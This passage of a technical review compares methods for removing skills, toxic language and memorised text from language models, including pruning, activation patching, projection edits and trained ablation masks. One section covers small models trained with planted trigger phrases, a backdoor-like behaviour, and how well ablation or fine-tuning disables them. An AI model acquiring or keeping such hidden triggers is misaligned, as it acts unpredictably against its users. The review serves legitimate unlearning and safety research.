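- the total effect, which is how far the logit changes when the layer's output gives way to its output on a different prompt.

In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that directly contributed 1.0 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3.

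The repair involves no training and happens as soon as the model runs with the part missing. Its cause remains unknown. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes networks to develop backups, but this model was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several model families and sizes when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Part of it came from the final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, the rescaling magnifies what is left.

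Pruning in rounds can remove backup neurons, because a neuron that becomes more active on code after another is removed gets a higher score and can be cut in the next round. Pochinkov and Schoots's comparison gives only modest support for this approach. On OPT-1.3B, ranking the neurons once and cutting them all in one step did slightly better at first, though the difference was close to statistical error. With heavier pruning, the one-step method behaved oddly, and accuracy on code sometimes rose as more neurons were removed. Pruning in rounds therefore seems to matter mainly when removing many neurons.

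Models can relearn what pruning removed. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned the most important concept neurons from language models that label names of people, places and organisations, then retrained the models until they performed as well as before. The concepts returned in other neurons, which came to represent a blend of their old concepts and the relearned ones. This shows that the surviving neurons can hold what the pruned ones held, but not that a pruned skill would come back during unrelated training, because the retraining rewarded the task that the pruning had damaged. Pruning the relearned concepts would be harder, since each of those neurons now serves more than one purpose.

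Pochinkov and Schoots believe that pruning is more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it, but they did not test this by retraining their pruned models, citing the expense.

### Weights that a model cannot lose

Self-repair makes many ablations have less effect than expected, but a few weights wreck the model when zeroed. In 2025 Yu and colleagues named them "super weights". They lie mostly in the matrix through which a feed-forward block writes to the residual stream, and they produce very large activations.

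Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Zeroing the super weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B, an open language model, and 3,663-fold in the smaller OLMo-1B. Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B also collapsed. OLMo-7B's score on ARC-Easy, a four-option science test, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. That score alone would understate the damage, because the model could no longer produce usable text.

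Subramanian and colleagues found no measurable effect in five other models and conclude that super weights are not universal, but their search may have missed super weights in those models. In the five models that collapsed, they zeroed positions that Yu and colleagues had already identified, whereas in the others they zeroed the largest weights. The result shows that size alone doesn't identify a super weight.

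Super weights are also poor targets for editing. Training only the largest weights (between 100 and 8,192 of them) reduced both OLMo models to chance accuracy on ARC-Easy. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%. Updating only the most important weights may therefore do more harm than updating randomly chosen ones.

Selective pruning may have accidentally removed such weights. When Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove toxic text from Llama-2-7B, two rounds of pruning, each cutting 0.5% of its feed-forward and attention neurons, reduced its MMLU score to 0% and raised its perplexity above 100,000. They saw no such collapse when they pruned only attention neurons, and they attribute it to the loss of a few "critical" feed-forward neurons with very large activations. The pruning score does not account for how large a neuron's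 activations are, because it is a ratio of their mean size on the forget set to their mean size on the retain set. Mean sizes of 300 and 200 give the same ratio as 0.03 and 0.02.

### Changing activations, or refusing to answer

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) contains the only direct comparison of selective pruning with newer methods. Li, Sun and Weng tested it and two methods of their own on Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, using MBPP (short Python problems), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge).

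Selective pruning removed mathematics well while leaving programming largely intact, but it failed to remove programming while keeping mathematics. The models produced nonsense even after only 0.01% of their neurons were cut. Li and colleagues attribute this to neurons that both skills share. Shared neurons would explain a loss of mathematics, but nonsense after so small a cut looks more like the collapse of Llama-2-7B. The retain set may also have contributed, because it consisted of mathematics problems. A neuron that general prose depends on could score high for pruning simply because school arithmetic makes little use of it. Pochinkov and Schoots had protected general text instead, so the two results don't contradict each other.

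Li and colleagues' first method, Neuron Adjust, changes activations while the model runs. For each neuron it fits one bell curve to the activations on the forget set, with mean μf and standard deviation σf, and another to those on the retain set, with μr and σr. If a new activation v fits the forget curve better, the method will probably replace it with

μr − σr × (v − μf)/σf.

Suppose the neuron's activation averages 2 on code, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The method changes an activation of 3, one standard deviation above the code average, to −0.5, one standard deviation below the mathematics average. The new value is ordinary for mathematics, but the reversal scrambles the neuron's contribution on code. In these tests the method adjusted at most 3% of neurons. It treats each neuron separately, so it can also change activations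 on prompts unrelated to the target skill. Adjusting more neurons removed more of the target skill with little effect on MMLU, though programming scores fell slightly when mathematics was the target.

Their second method, Key Space Detection, uses all the activations of a feed-forward layer together. It averages them over the forget set and draws a box around the averages that extends a fixed number of standard deviations each way. If the activations for a new prompt fall inside the box, the system stops and prints "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box of 15 to 20 standard deviations contained nearly all the mathematics prompts and none of the programming ones.

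Key Space Detection, applied to programming and math together in Llama-3-70B, lowered the MBPP score from 61.1% to 0.5% and GSM8K from 47.5% to 8.1%, while MMLU moved only from 64.9% to 64.8%. No pruning result comes close to this selectivity. But the method works as a filter and leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can still program, and anyone who has the weights can run them without the filter. The tiny loss on MMLU therefore shows that the filter rarely interferes with other tasks, not that programming can be removed without damaging other abilities. Only a developer who keeps control of the running system can rely on this method.

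### Removal with a low-rank update

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) make small changes to a model's weights in *SCALPEL*. They start from the premise that a skill may be spread thinly over many neurons that also do other work, so that no set of whole neurons corresponds to it. They freeze the original weights and add a trainable update to each attention and feed-forward matrix. Each update has rank two, so it can change the matrix's output along only two directions. In this report's terms, the method is targeted editing, although its full name includes the word "ablation".

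Training shrinks the gap

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

towards zero, until the model has no preference between the two. A preservation term runs ordinary text through the model and penalises any output from the added updates, which pushes them to respond only to the target skill. Two further terms keep the updates small and concentrated in few places.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the method reduced accuracy by 0.20 to 0.43 on five skills, including translation and moral reasoning. Perplexity was 11.1 before and 11.1 or 11.2 after. The average score on 24 other tasks fell from 0.50 to no lower than 0.47. Accuracy fell most on a task that involves identifying which person in a sentence receives something. On that task, the eight rival methods removed less of the skill and raised perplexity to between 20 and 210.

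However, SCALPEL was compared only with weak methods. Fu and colleagues took techniques for locating important parts of a network and turned them into removal methods by adding random noise to the ten parts each technique ranked highest. SCALPEL trains with an explicit preservation term, so it should beat added noise. The tests were also small, with 20 to 40 questions per skill, so SCALPEL's lead of 0.02 over the nearest alternative on translation amounts to a single question. Fu and colleagues did not test programming or compare SCALPEL with selective pruning, so their results give no basis for ranking the two methods.

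### Outdated programming interfaces

A developer may want to remove only a small part of a model's programming knowledge. Software libraries replace old functions with new ones, but models trained on old code keep suggesting the old names. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, tried to remove this behaviour from three code models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights. They searched open-source repositories for code that calls functions from eight Python libraries, and kept only the places where the model used the outdated function in at least one of five attempts. One such function is torch.norm, which torch.linalg.norm has replaced.

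They compared eight methods of unlearning by further training with AdaLoRA-L, an edit that trains the model to produce the named replacement. To look for nearby damage, they picked unrelated code that resembled the forget set and checked whether each model still called the same functions there. HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, measured general ability. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, in per cent:

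| Method | Outdated function used | Replacement used | Unrelated calls kept | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5 | 19.6 | – | 51.8 |
| Gradient difference | 5.4 | 35.3 | 95.2 | 51.2 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 13.1 | 27.4 | 91.6 | 53.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1 | 3.9 | 53.4 | 42.7 |
| Training on random labels | 0.03 | 0.07 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.8 | 88.0 | 43.0 | 4.3 |

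Gradient difference cut the use of outdated functions by more than four-fifths, and the model solved one fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems. Gradient ascent, the same method without the retain term, caused much larger losses, so the retain term prevents much of the damage. AdaLoRA-L nearly always produced the replacement function but removed almost all other programming ability, even though it changes only the layers that seem most relevant to the outdated function. Often the natural way to continue a piece of code uses neither the old function nor its official successor, and an edit that forces the model to use the successor suppresses those alternatives.

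The comparison favours gradient difference, even though all nine methods were run on the same models and tests. Of the eight unlearning methods, only gradient difference and one other trained on retain data, which Liu and colleagues had drawn from the model's own acceptable answers. They also took each method's settings from earlier papers and did not compare the methods at equal levels of removal. On this model, gradient difference beat negative preference optimisation on both removal and unrelated calls. On StarCoder2, it removed more but kept 85.2% of unrelated calls, compared with 99.7% for negative preference optimisation, and the results don't show which method would do better at equal removal.

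HumanEval scores did not reflect much of the nearby damage. With gradient difference, DeepSeek-Coder's score rose from 57.3% to 57.9%, while almost a quarter of its calls in similar but unrelated code changed. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the same method worked better for some libraries than others, reducing outdated PyTorch calls from 34.3% to 6.3% but outdated SciPy calls only from 31.7% to 19.5%. Functions that went out of date after a model's training data ended were harder to remove than those already outdated by then, perhaps because the model had seen little code that used alternatives.

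## Toxic text in language models

Language models learn insults, slurs and threats from web text, and often continue an abusive prompt in the same tone. Toxic language, unlike code, can appear in text on any subject. Classifiers such as Google's Perspective API and the open-source Detoxify score a passage's toxicity from 0 to 1, and researchers usually report a model's average score on prompts that tend to provoke abuse. The classifiers respond to offensive wording, so gibberish scores low. A lower score is therefore weak evidence of a successful edit unless the model still writes sensible text.

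### Cutting 12 connections in GPT-2

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to make GPT-2 Small less toxic by ablating connections between its components. An attention head that contributes to toxic text may also be useful for other text, and cutting one of its connections leaves its output available to every other component.

They described the model as a graph with 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, 12 feed-forward blocks, the input and the output. Each node's input is the sum of what earlier nodes added to the residual stream, so each term can count as a separate connection. There are 158 × 157 / 2 = 12,403 pairs of nodes. The 12 heads in a layer run in parallel and don't feed one another, which rules out 66 pairs in each of the 12 layers and leaves 11,611 connections.

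To choose which ones to cut, they trained an ablation mask with one number w, between 0 and 1, for each connection. The receiving part reads

w × (the sender's actual output) + (1 − w) × (a constant),

where the constant is zero or the sender's mean output. Training minimises

(loss on ordinary text) − α × (loss on toxic text) + λ × (a penalty for cuts).

The ordinary text was 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, which stood in for GPT-2's training data. The toxic text came from 4chan posts that Perspective had scored above 0.9. The weight λ grew during training, so the search first found cuts that worked and then reduced their number. The mask cut 12 connections with zero as the constant, and 84 with means and a slightly smaller α.

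Li and colleagues argue that a mask suits this task because the training objective is flawed. OpenWebText contains some toxic text, so the objective's first term rewards the model for predicting abuse while the second penalises it. If training could change all the weights, the model could satisfy both terms by memorising the posts in the toxic set and doing badly only on those. A mask of 11,611 on-off switches leaves much less room for this.

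They compared the masks with gradient ascent on the toxic posts and with two other methods that change the weights. Joint fine-tuning used the first two terms of the formula above. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model on toxic text, works out how far each weight moved, and moves the original weights the same distance the other way:

new weights = original weights − (toxic copy's weights − original weights).

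The original model's replies to toxic prompts had an average toxicity of 0.453. The 12 cuts lowered this to 0.328, while the loss on ordinary text rose only from 4.264 to 4.280. The 84 cuts lowered toxicity to 0.280, and the loss on ordinary text fell slightly to 4.180, perhaps because the mask was trained on similar text. Task arithmetic lowered toxicity to 0.351 but raised the loss to 4.427. Gradient ascent lowered toxicity to 0.015, but the model collapsed. Its loss on ordinary text was 15.287, higher than the 10.8 it would have had if it gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability.

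Joint fine-tuning scored far better than the rest on these two measures, with a toxicity of 0.009 and an ordinary loss of 4.240. But Li and colleagues also measured the loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text. Joint fine-tuning raised this loss from 4.617 to 7.402, which makes the perplexity about 16 times as high. The 12 cuts left this loss at 4.623 and the 84 cuts at 4.515. The fine-tuned model apparently became incoherent after toxic text. Its toxicity score comes from replies to toxic prompts, so part of the fall to 0.009 may reflect this incoherence.

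The experiment did not compare the methods at equal levels of toxicity removal. Joint fine-tuning removed 98% of the measured toxicity, while the 12 cuts removed 28% and the 84 cuts removed 38%. Each method appears at a single setting, so the results don't show whether milder fine-tuning could remove 28% without the damage, or whether a mask could ever remove 98%. Task arithmetic is the closest match to the 12 cuts. It removed less toxicity (23%) and harmed performance on both kinds of ordinary text more.

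Li and colleagues defined removal as a high loss on toxic text. Task arithmetic did better than the 12 cuts on this measure, raising the loss from 4.954 to 5.357 in their table, while the 12 cuts raised it only to 5.027 and 84 cuts lowered it to 4.895. This contradicts their statement that the 12 cuts beat task arithmetic on every measure. The ablated models wrote less abuse but could still predict it about as well as before.

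### How direct preference optimisation reduces toxicity

Later studies mostly compare their methods with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training models to follow human preferences. Each training example is a prompt with two continuations, one preferred and one rejected. DPO minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))]),

where π is a continuation's probability under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. Put simply, training makes the preferred continuation more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start. For toxicity, researchers use 24,576 prompts built from Wikipedia sentences, each with a harmless continuation and an abusive one.

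In 2024 Lee and colleagues proposed that DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of a small number of "toxic neurons", which push the model towards swear words. If so, a developer could ablate those neurons instead of training the model with DPO. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-2 Medium in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, and added Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B in a 2025 revision. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish toxic from harmless comments using the model's internal state, and this gave them a direction for toxicity. They classed a neuron as toxic if the vector it writes to the residual stream points along that direction.

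The 2024 version includes true ablations. Setting the 100 most toxic of GPT-2 Medium's 98,304 feed-forward neurons to zero lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.403, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.208. Zeroing the top 1,000 lowered it only to 0.436. Many toxic neurons have slightly negative activations, so their output opposes the toxic direction, and zeroing them removes that benefit. When Yang and colleagues ablated only toxic neurons with positive activations, ablating 1,000 lowered toxicity to 0.320 but raised perplexity from 21.7 to 30.0. Ablating another 1,000 barely lowered toxicity further.

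The main test in the revised version was activation patching, which sets a neuron's activation in the original model to its value after DPO. Unlike zero ablation, patching keeps the neuron contributing at a new level, which may be lower, higher or negative, and it requires a DPO-trained model to copy from. Patching the neurons whose output pushes the model towards toxic words reproduced only about 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model.

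The rest of the effect came from neurons that the earlier explanation had left out. A neuron writes its activation multiplied by its vector, so there are four ways for it to become less toxic:

| The neuron's vector points | Activation before DPO | Change that lowers toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Becomes smaller |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Becomes larger |
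| Away from toxicity | Negative | Moves closer to zero |

A neuron whose vector has a component of −0.5 along the toxic direction and whose activation is −0.2 adds 0.1 of toxicity. If DPO moves the activation to −0.1, the neuron adds only 0.05. Each such change is tiny, but about half the neurons in the three larger models, and 87% in GPT-2 Medium, have negative activations.

After DPO, between 52% and 58% of each model's neurons contributed less toxicity, while the rest contributed more. In GPT-2 Medium, the reductions totalled 48.0 in units of the toxic direction, but the increases left a net reduction of only 7.2. Yang and colleagues then patched all the neurons whose toxicity had fallen, across the four groups, and no others. The perplexities below are calculated from the logarithms in their results. Word overlap (F1) compares the model's continuations with real Wikipedia text.

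| Model | Version | Toxicity | Perplexity | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Original | 0.545 | 21.8 | 0.193 |
| | DPO | 0.210 | 23.3 | 0.195 |
| | Four groups patched | 0.139 | 21.8 | 0.169 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 0.496 | 7.0 | 0.225 |
| | DPO | 0.241 | 14.7 | 0.221 |
| | Four groups patched | 0.278 | 7.0 | 0.207 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 0.488 | 100 | 0.231 |
| | DPO | 0.245 | 172 | 0.228 |
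| | Four groups patched | 0.260 | 98 | 0.213 |

Patching reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and exceeded it in GPT-2 Medium. Patching can outperform DPO because it copies only DPO's helpful changes. It also greatly reduced toxicity in Mistral, though the paper's tables give inconsistent figures for some of that model's results. GPT-2 Medium's original toxicity is higher in this version of the paper than in the 2024 version (0.545 against 0.453), so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

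The two measures of capability loss, perplexity and word overlap, gave conflicting results, so neither is enough on its own to establish that a method did no damage. Patching did not change perplexity in any of the three models but lowered word overlap by 8% to 12%. DPO barely changed word overlap but doubled Llama's perplexity, even though Yang and colleagues had tuned the training to preserve both.

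Yang and colleagues also built a method that needs no DPO-trained model. It picks the neurons whose vectors point most strongly towards or away from toxicity, and shifts each activation by 1% in the less toxic direction. Adjusting 55% of the neurons matched or beat DPO in the three models above. With 80% of the neurons, Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.199 and its perplexity improved slightly, to 94. Word overlap dropped from 0.231 to 0.188, a loss that measuring perplexity alone would have missed.

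### Projecting toxicity out of the weights

A further option is to remove toxic directions from the weights in a single calculation. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, do this with a method called ProFS. It starts from pairs of toxic and harmless sentences and has four steps:

1. In each of the upper layers, subtract the model's vector for the harmless sentence from its vector for the toxic one.
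2. Remove from these differences the part that lies along the average harmless vector.
3. Find the few directions that account for most of what remains, using singular value decomposition. GPT-2 needed two directions, and the larger models ten.
4. Replace the matrix W through which the feed-forward block writes to the residual stream with (I − P)W, where P picks out the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions.

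The edited feed-forward blocks can no longer add anything along those directions, though attention heads still can. The edit uses the same arithmetic as ablating a direction, but it changes the stored weights once, and the model then runs as normal. In GPT-2 Medium, the first two directions corresponded to swear words and insults. The next two corresponded to ordinary topics such as news and politics, so removing too many directions would start to affect other subjects.

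Step 2 keeps the edit from removing the average vector, which mostly represents punctuation and very common words that the model needs everywhere. Without this step, toxicity in GPT-2 Medium fell from 48.0% to 9.9%, but perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. With it, toxicity fell to 26.8% and perplexity rose only to 32.5.

Uppaal and colleagues present ProFS as more effective than DPO, which lowered toxicity to 36.4% with 2,000 training pairs, four times as many as ProFS used. DPO's perplexity was only 29.9, however, so ProFS removed more and also cost more. Their tests with different amounts of data allow a rough comparison at equal removal:

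| Method | Training pairs | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFS | 20 | 38.7 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 500 | 37.6 | 29.8 |
| ProFS | 500 | 26.8 | 32.5 |

At a toxicity of about 38%, DPO had almost no effect on perplexity, while ProFS raised it by more than two points. Using fewer pairs is a crude way to weaken ProFS because it makes the estimated directions less accurate, and removing one direction instead of two might have raised perplexity less. Still, these figures are not evidence that ProFS does less damage than DPO for the same reduction in toxicity.

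ProFS has a clearer advantage when the data are mislabelled. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and harmless labels in half the pairs, DPO made the model slightly more toxic than the original, at 51.4%, while ProFS still reduced toxicity to 28.2%. The swaps affect ProFS less because they only reverse the sign of the difference between a pair's vectors, which still lies along the same line through the origin.

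### What general benchmarks add

Uppaal and colleagues also ran seven reasoning and knowledge tests on four models with 6 to 7 billion weights. ProFS changed each model's average score by −0.6 to +0.6 points, with the largest fall in Mistral-7B, from 64.2% to 63.6%. DPO lowered no model's average by more than 0.02 points.

A 2026 comparison covers more methods. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, introduce REPO, which trains the model against a small classifier. The classifier reads the model's last layer, one token at a time, and tries to tell whether the token comes from a toxic continuation or a harmless one. The model trains to make the two indistinguishable, while a second term keeps its predictions on harmless text close to the original's. They compared REPO with DPO, negative preference optimisation,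 RMU and circuit breakers, another method that alters the model's internal state on unwanted text. These are the results for Gemma-2B:

| Method | Toxicity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.486 | 0.418 |
| REPO | 0.215 | 0.422 |
| DPO | 0.244 | 0.422 |
| RMU | 0.356 | 0.411 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.412 | 0.418 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.439 | 0.423 |

Sepahvand and colleagues conclude that reducing toxicity does not harm performance on other tasks. The results for REPO and DPO support this, since they removed 56% and 50% of the toxicity without lowering the MMLU score. The results for the other methods are weaker evidence. Negative preference optimisation has the highest MMLU score but removed only 10% of the toxicity, and circuit breakers removed 15%, so there was little reason to expect either to cause damage. Each score has a sampling error of about 0.4 points,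 so even RMU's fall of 0.7 points is hard to distinguish from noise.

MMLU also can't detect the failure that joint fine-tuning caused in GPT-2 Small. In Sepahvand and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 edited with RMU gave largely unintelligible replies to toxic prompts, and its perplexity on toxic continuations rose from 18 to 2,080. None of these papers measured whether the altered models could still recognise abuse, explain why a remark is offensive, or summarise a hostile message. These are the harmless abilities closest to the behaviour being removed, and a moderation tool would depend on them.

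### Is toxicity too widely spread to cut out?

In GPT-2, ablating a few parts has removed between a quarter and just under half of the measured toxicity while leaving the model able to write. No study in this group removed much more by ablation alone. The same mask method worked far better on a narrower target. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then cut 400 of its 38,000 connections. Its accuracy on the digit 3 fell from nearly perfect to 21%, where guessing would give 20%, while its accuracy on other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

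Yang and colleagues' results suggest that toxicity in a language model is spread too thinly for a few cuts to remove it. But those results show how DPO reduces toxicity, and other methods may work differently. DPO starts from a working model and is penalised for departing from it, so it would probably make many small changes even if a few large cuts could reduce toxicity as much. Yang and colleagues suspect that the spread is a by-product of the training term that preserves the model's other abilities. Their ablations are more direct evidence, since zeroing 1,000 neurons achieved only about half of DPO's reduction in toxicity and noticeably damaged the model. However, they chose the neurons by the direction of their output vectors, and a search that tested the effect of each cut, as the mask does, might find a better set.

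How concentrated toxicity looks also depends on which parts are counted. ProFS removed 44% of the toxicity in GPT-2 Medium by deleting only two of the 1,024 directions in the upper layers, but thousands of neurons write partly along those two directions. A single connection in Li and colleagues' graph carries the whole output of a head or feed-forward block, so twelve connections can affect far more of the computation than twelve neurons.

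There is some evidence that a few neurons can *cause* toxicity. Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons in the DPO-trained GPT-2 Medium by ten, and the toxicity returned. Yang and colleagues object that this pushes the neurons well beyond their original levels. Their own replication makes the objection less convincing, because just doubling the weights raised toxicity from 0.208 to 0.487, above the original model's score. Still, a behaviour does not necessarily depend on a part that can produce it when amplified.

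Toxicity also takes several forms. Yang and colleagues looked for several toxic directions in GPT-2 Medium and found that the first corresponded to strong swear words, the second to milder insults and the third to sexual terms. About three-quarters of the neurons' vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another. Ablating such a neuron could reduce one kind of toxicity and increase another, which helps to explain why ablating more neurons soon stopped reducing toxicity.

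Sepahvand and colleagues' results suggest another limit on ablation. REPO changed the weights more than DPO did, yet in the example they plotted, it changed the model's internal state almost only at the toxic tokens. When they gave the classifier averages over short stretches of text instead of single tokens, the changes spread to neighbouring words, and the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving fluency got worse. An ablated part is missing at every token, toxic or not. Further training can change how a model responds to toxic text while leaving its other responses nearly unchanged, so it may have an advantage over ablation even if toxicity depends on only a few parts.

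## Text memorised word for word

A memorised passage is a narrower target than abusive language because it is one fixed string of tokens, and anyone can check whether the model still produces it. Developers want to remove such passages when they contain private data or copyrighted text. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) use the common test for memorisation. They take a passage of n tokens from the training data, give the model the first k, and let it continue with its most likely token at each step. The passage counts as memorised if the model produces the other n − k tokens exactly.

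### Small models with planted errors

Testing a removal method requires a list of what the model has memorised, and few public models come with one. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore trained their own transformers, with 0.4 to 9.6 million weights, and planted unwanted material in the training data. Some models learned number sequences in which each number is a fixed multiple of the one before (keeping only the remainder after division by 20,134). Others learned English from Wikipedia. The planted material came in two forms:

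- **Noise.** In 1,000 training sequences, random entries went up or down by one, so that 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11. The test gives the model the first 50 tokens of the correct sequence and checks whether it continues with the 50 tokens of the noisy version.
- **Triggers.** After a certain token or phrase, the rest of the sequence consists of one token repeated. In the arithmetic models, the test uses sequences held back from training, so the model must have learned a rule and not just a passage.

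They compared 17 methods. Three change the original training to try to prevent memorisation, and these did poorly. In the arithmetic model, one of them almost eliminated the noise but left 99.8% of the triggers, while another prevented both but cut accuracy to about 40%. Three more fine-tune the trained model with five passes through corrected versions of the planted sequences ("clean"), all the other training data ("extra"), or both. The remaining eleven, which the paper calls unlearning, work by ablation.

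### Neurons, single weights and a trained mask

Five of the ablation methods switch off whole neurons. They rank the neurons by their importance to the memorised sequences, using measures such as the size of their activations, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. The other six set individual weights to zero, so they can cut one input to a neuron and leave its other inputs alone. Several of these rank the weights by gradient, which is how quickly the loss on the memorised sequences changes as a weight changes.

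BalancedSubnet, the method that Sakarvadia and colleagues recommend, learns which weights to cut:

1. Give every weight a score, random at first.
2. In each layer, set a fixed share of the weights, those with the highest scores, to zero.
3. Run the model and compute w × (loss on ordinary sequences) − (1 − w) × (loss on memorised sequences), where w is between 0.5 and 0.9.
4. Adjust the scores to make this total smaller, restore the original weights, and repeat from step 2.

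Cutting a weight is a yes-or-no choice with no useful gradient, so training adjusts the scores as if the choice were gradual. The cuts become permanent when training ends. A simpler version of the method, called Subnet, leaves out the loss on ordinary sequences, so comparing it with the full version shows what this retain term contributes. Li, Davies and Nadeau's mask for toxic text in GPT-2 worked on the same principle but cut connections between components instead of individual weights.

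### Ablation compared with fine-tuning

These are some of the results for a four-layer arithmetic model with planted noise:

| Method | Noisy sequences reproduced (%) | Accuracy (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.73 | 96.98 | – |
| Neuron ablation by activation | 0.00 | 87.41 | 0.3 |
| Subnet | 0.82 | 92.83 | 0.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.06 | 96.11 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 0.00 | 87.79 | 2.7 |
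| Fine-tuning on clean and extra data | 0.00 | 96.98 | 26.5 |

Ablating neurons chosen by their activation removed every noisy sequence but lowered accuracy by almost ten points. BalancedSubnet lowered it by less than one point, and fine-tuning on clean and extra data did not lower it. Fine-tuning on only the clean versions of the noisy sequences was fast but lowered accuracy as much as neuron ablation did, because those sequences all came from one of the five multiplication tasks the model had learned.

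The four-layer language model with planted triggers was much harder to repair:

| Method | Triggers still working (%) | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 63.2 | – |
| Each of the five neuron methods | 100 | 63.0–63.2 | 0.2–2,385 |
| Subnet | 97 | 109.8 | 0.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0 | 71.9 | 918 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 0 | 79.9 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning on clean and extra data | 0 | 57.9 | 3,761 |

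None of the neuron methods disabled a single trigger, and BalancedSubnet was the only ablation method that disabled more than 7% of them. Perplexity stayed nearly constant under the neuron methods, which suggests that the selected settings hardly changed the model. Sakarvadia and colleagues reported the setting with the best combined score for removal and perplexity. By their formula, a setting that disabled every trigger would have scored better than one that did nothing, unless it more than tripled perplexity. Apparently no tested setting disabled every trigger within that limit, though none ablated more than a tenth of the neurons. Neuron ablation did work in the arithmetic model, where one method cut the share of working triggers from 99.5% to 0.2% with almost no loss of accuracy, and did so faster than BalancedSubnet.

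In Sakarvadia and colleagues' tables, ablation beats fine-tuning only on speed, although they conclude that ablation is vastly better. Fine-tuning on clean and extra data removed at least as much of the planted material as the ablation method BalancedSubnet in all four combinations of model and material, and it always left the model with better accuracy or perplexity. The fine-tuned model's perplexity was also better than the original's, probably because it had trained for longer on ordinary text.

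BalancedSubnet was between four and 39 times faster than fine-tuning on extra data, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Ablation runs that took longer than fine-tuning were normally excluded, and the times cover only the chosen run, although BalancedSubnet's search covered 72 settings. If each setting took as long as the chosen one, the search would take about seven minutes for the arithmetic model and 18 hours for the language model with triggers. Fine-tuning, which used a fixed recipe, took 27 seconds for the arithmetic model and about an hour for the language model.

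The cost argument against fine-tuning is stronger for large models, where the "extra" data could be most of the original training corpus. A developer may not have that corpus, or the money to train on it again. But Sakarvadia and colleagues did not fine-tune large models, so they did not measure how well a shorter, cheaper run would work on them.

### Pythia at nearly matched removal

They did run eight of the ablation methods on Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. Another group had already published 505 memorised passages for each model. Four methods left almost the same share of these passages in the smaller model, so their side effects can be compared fairly:

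| Method | Passages reproduced (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original Pythia 2.8B | 53.5 | 22.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1 | 23.0 |
| Neuron ablation by activation | 8.9 | 27.9 |
| Subnet | 9.9 | 30.1 |
| Hard Concrete, another neuron method | 8.7 | 31.8 |

BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by 5%, whereas the other three methods raised it by 27% to 44%. The difference between BalancedSubnet and Subnet is the damage that the retain term prevented. In the larger model, BalancedSubnet cut recitation from 89.3% to 6.5% and raised perplexity by 17%. Ablation by activation left recitation at 7.1% and raised perplexity by 31%.

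The number of weights removed is a poor guide to the damage. BalancedSubnet and Subnet cut roughly 2% to 10% of Pythia's weights, while most of the other weight methods cut less than 0.01% and did more harm. However, the Pythia tests measured capability loss only by perplexity, which can miss the loss of a skill that affects few tokens.

### Why memorised text lies in flat directions

BalancedSubnet needs examples of the text to remove. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, describe an ablation method that needs them only to choose its settings. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Near a trained model's weights, a step of size t raises the loss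 by roughly

½ × curvature × t².

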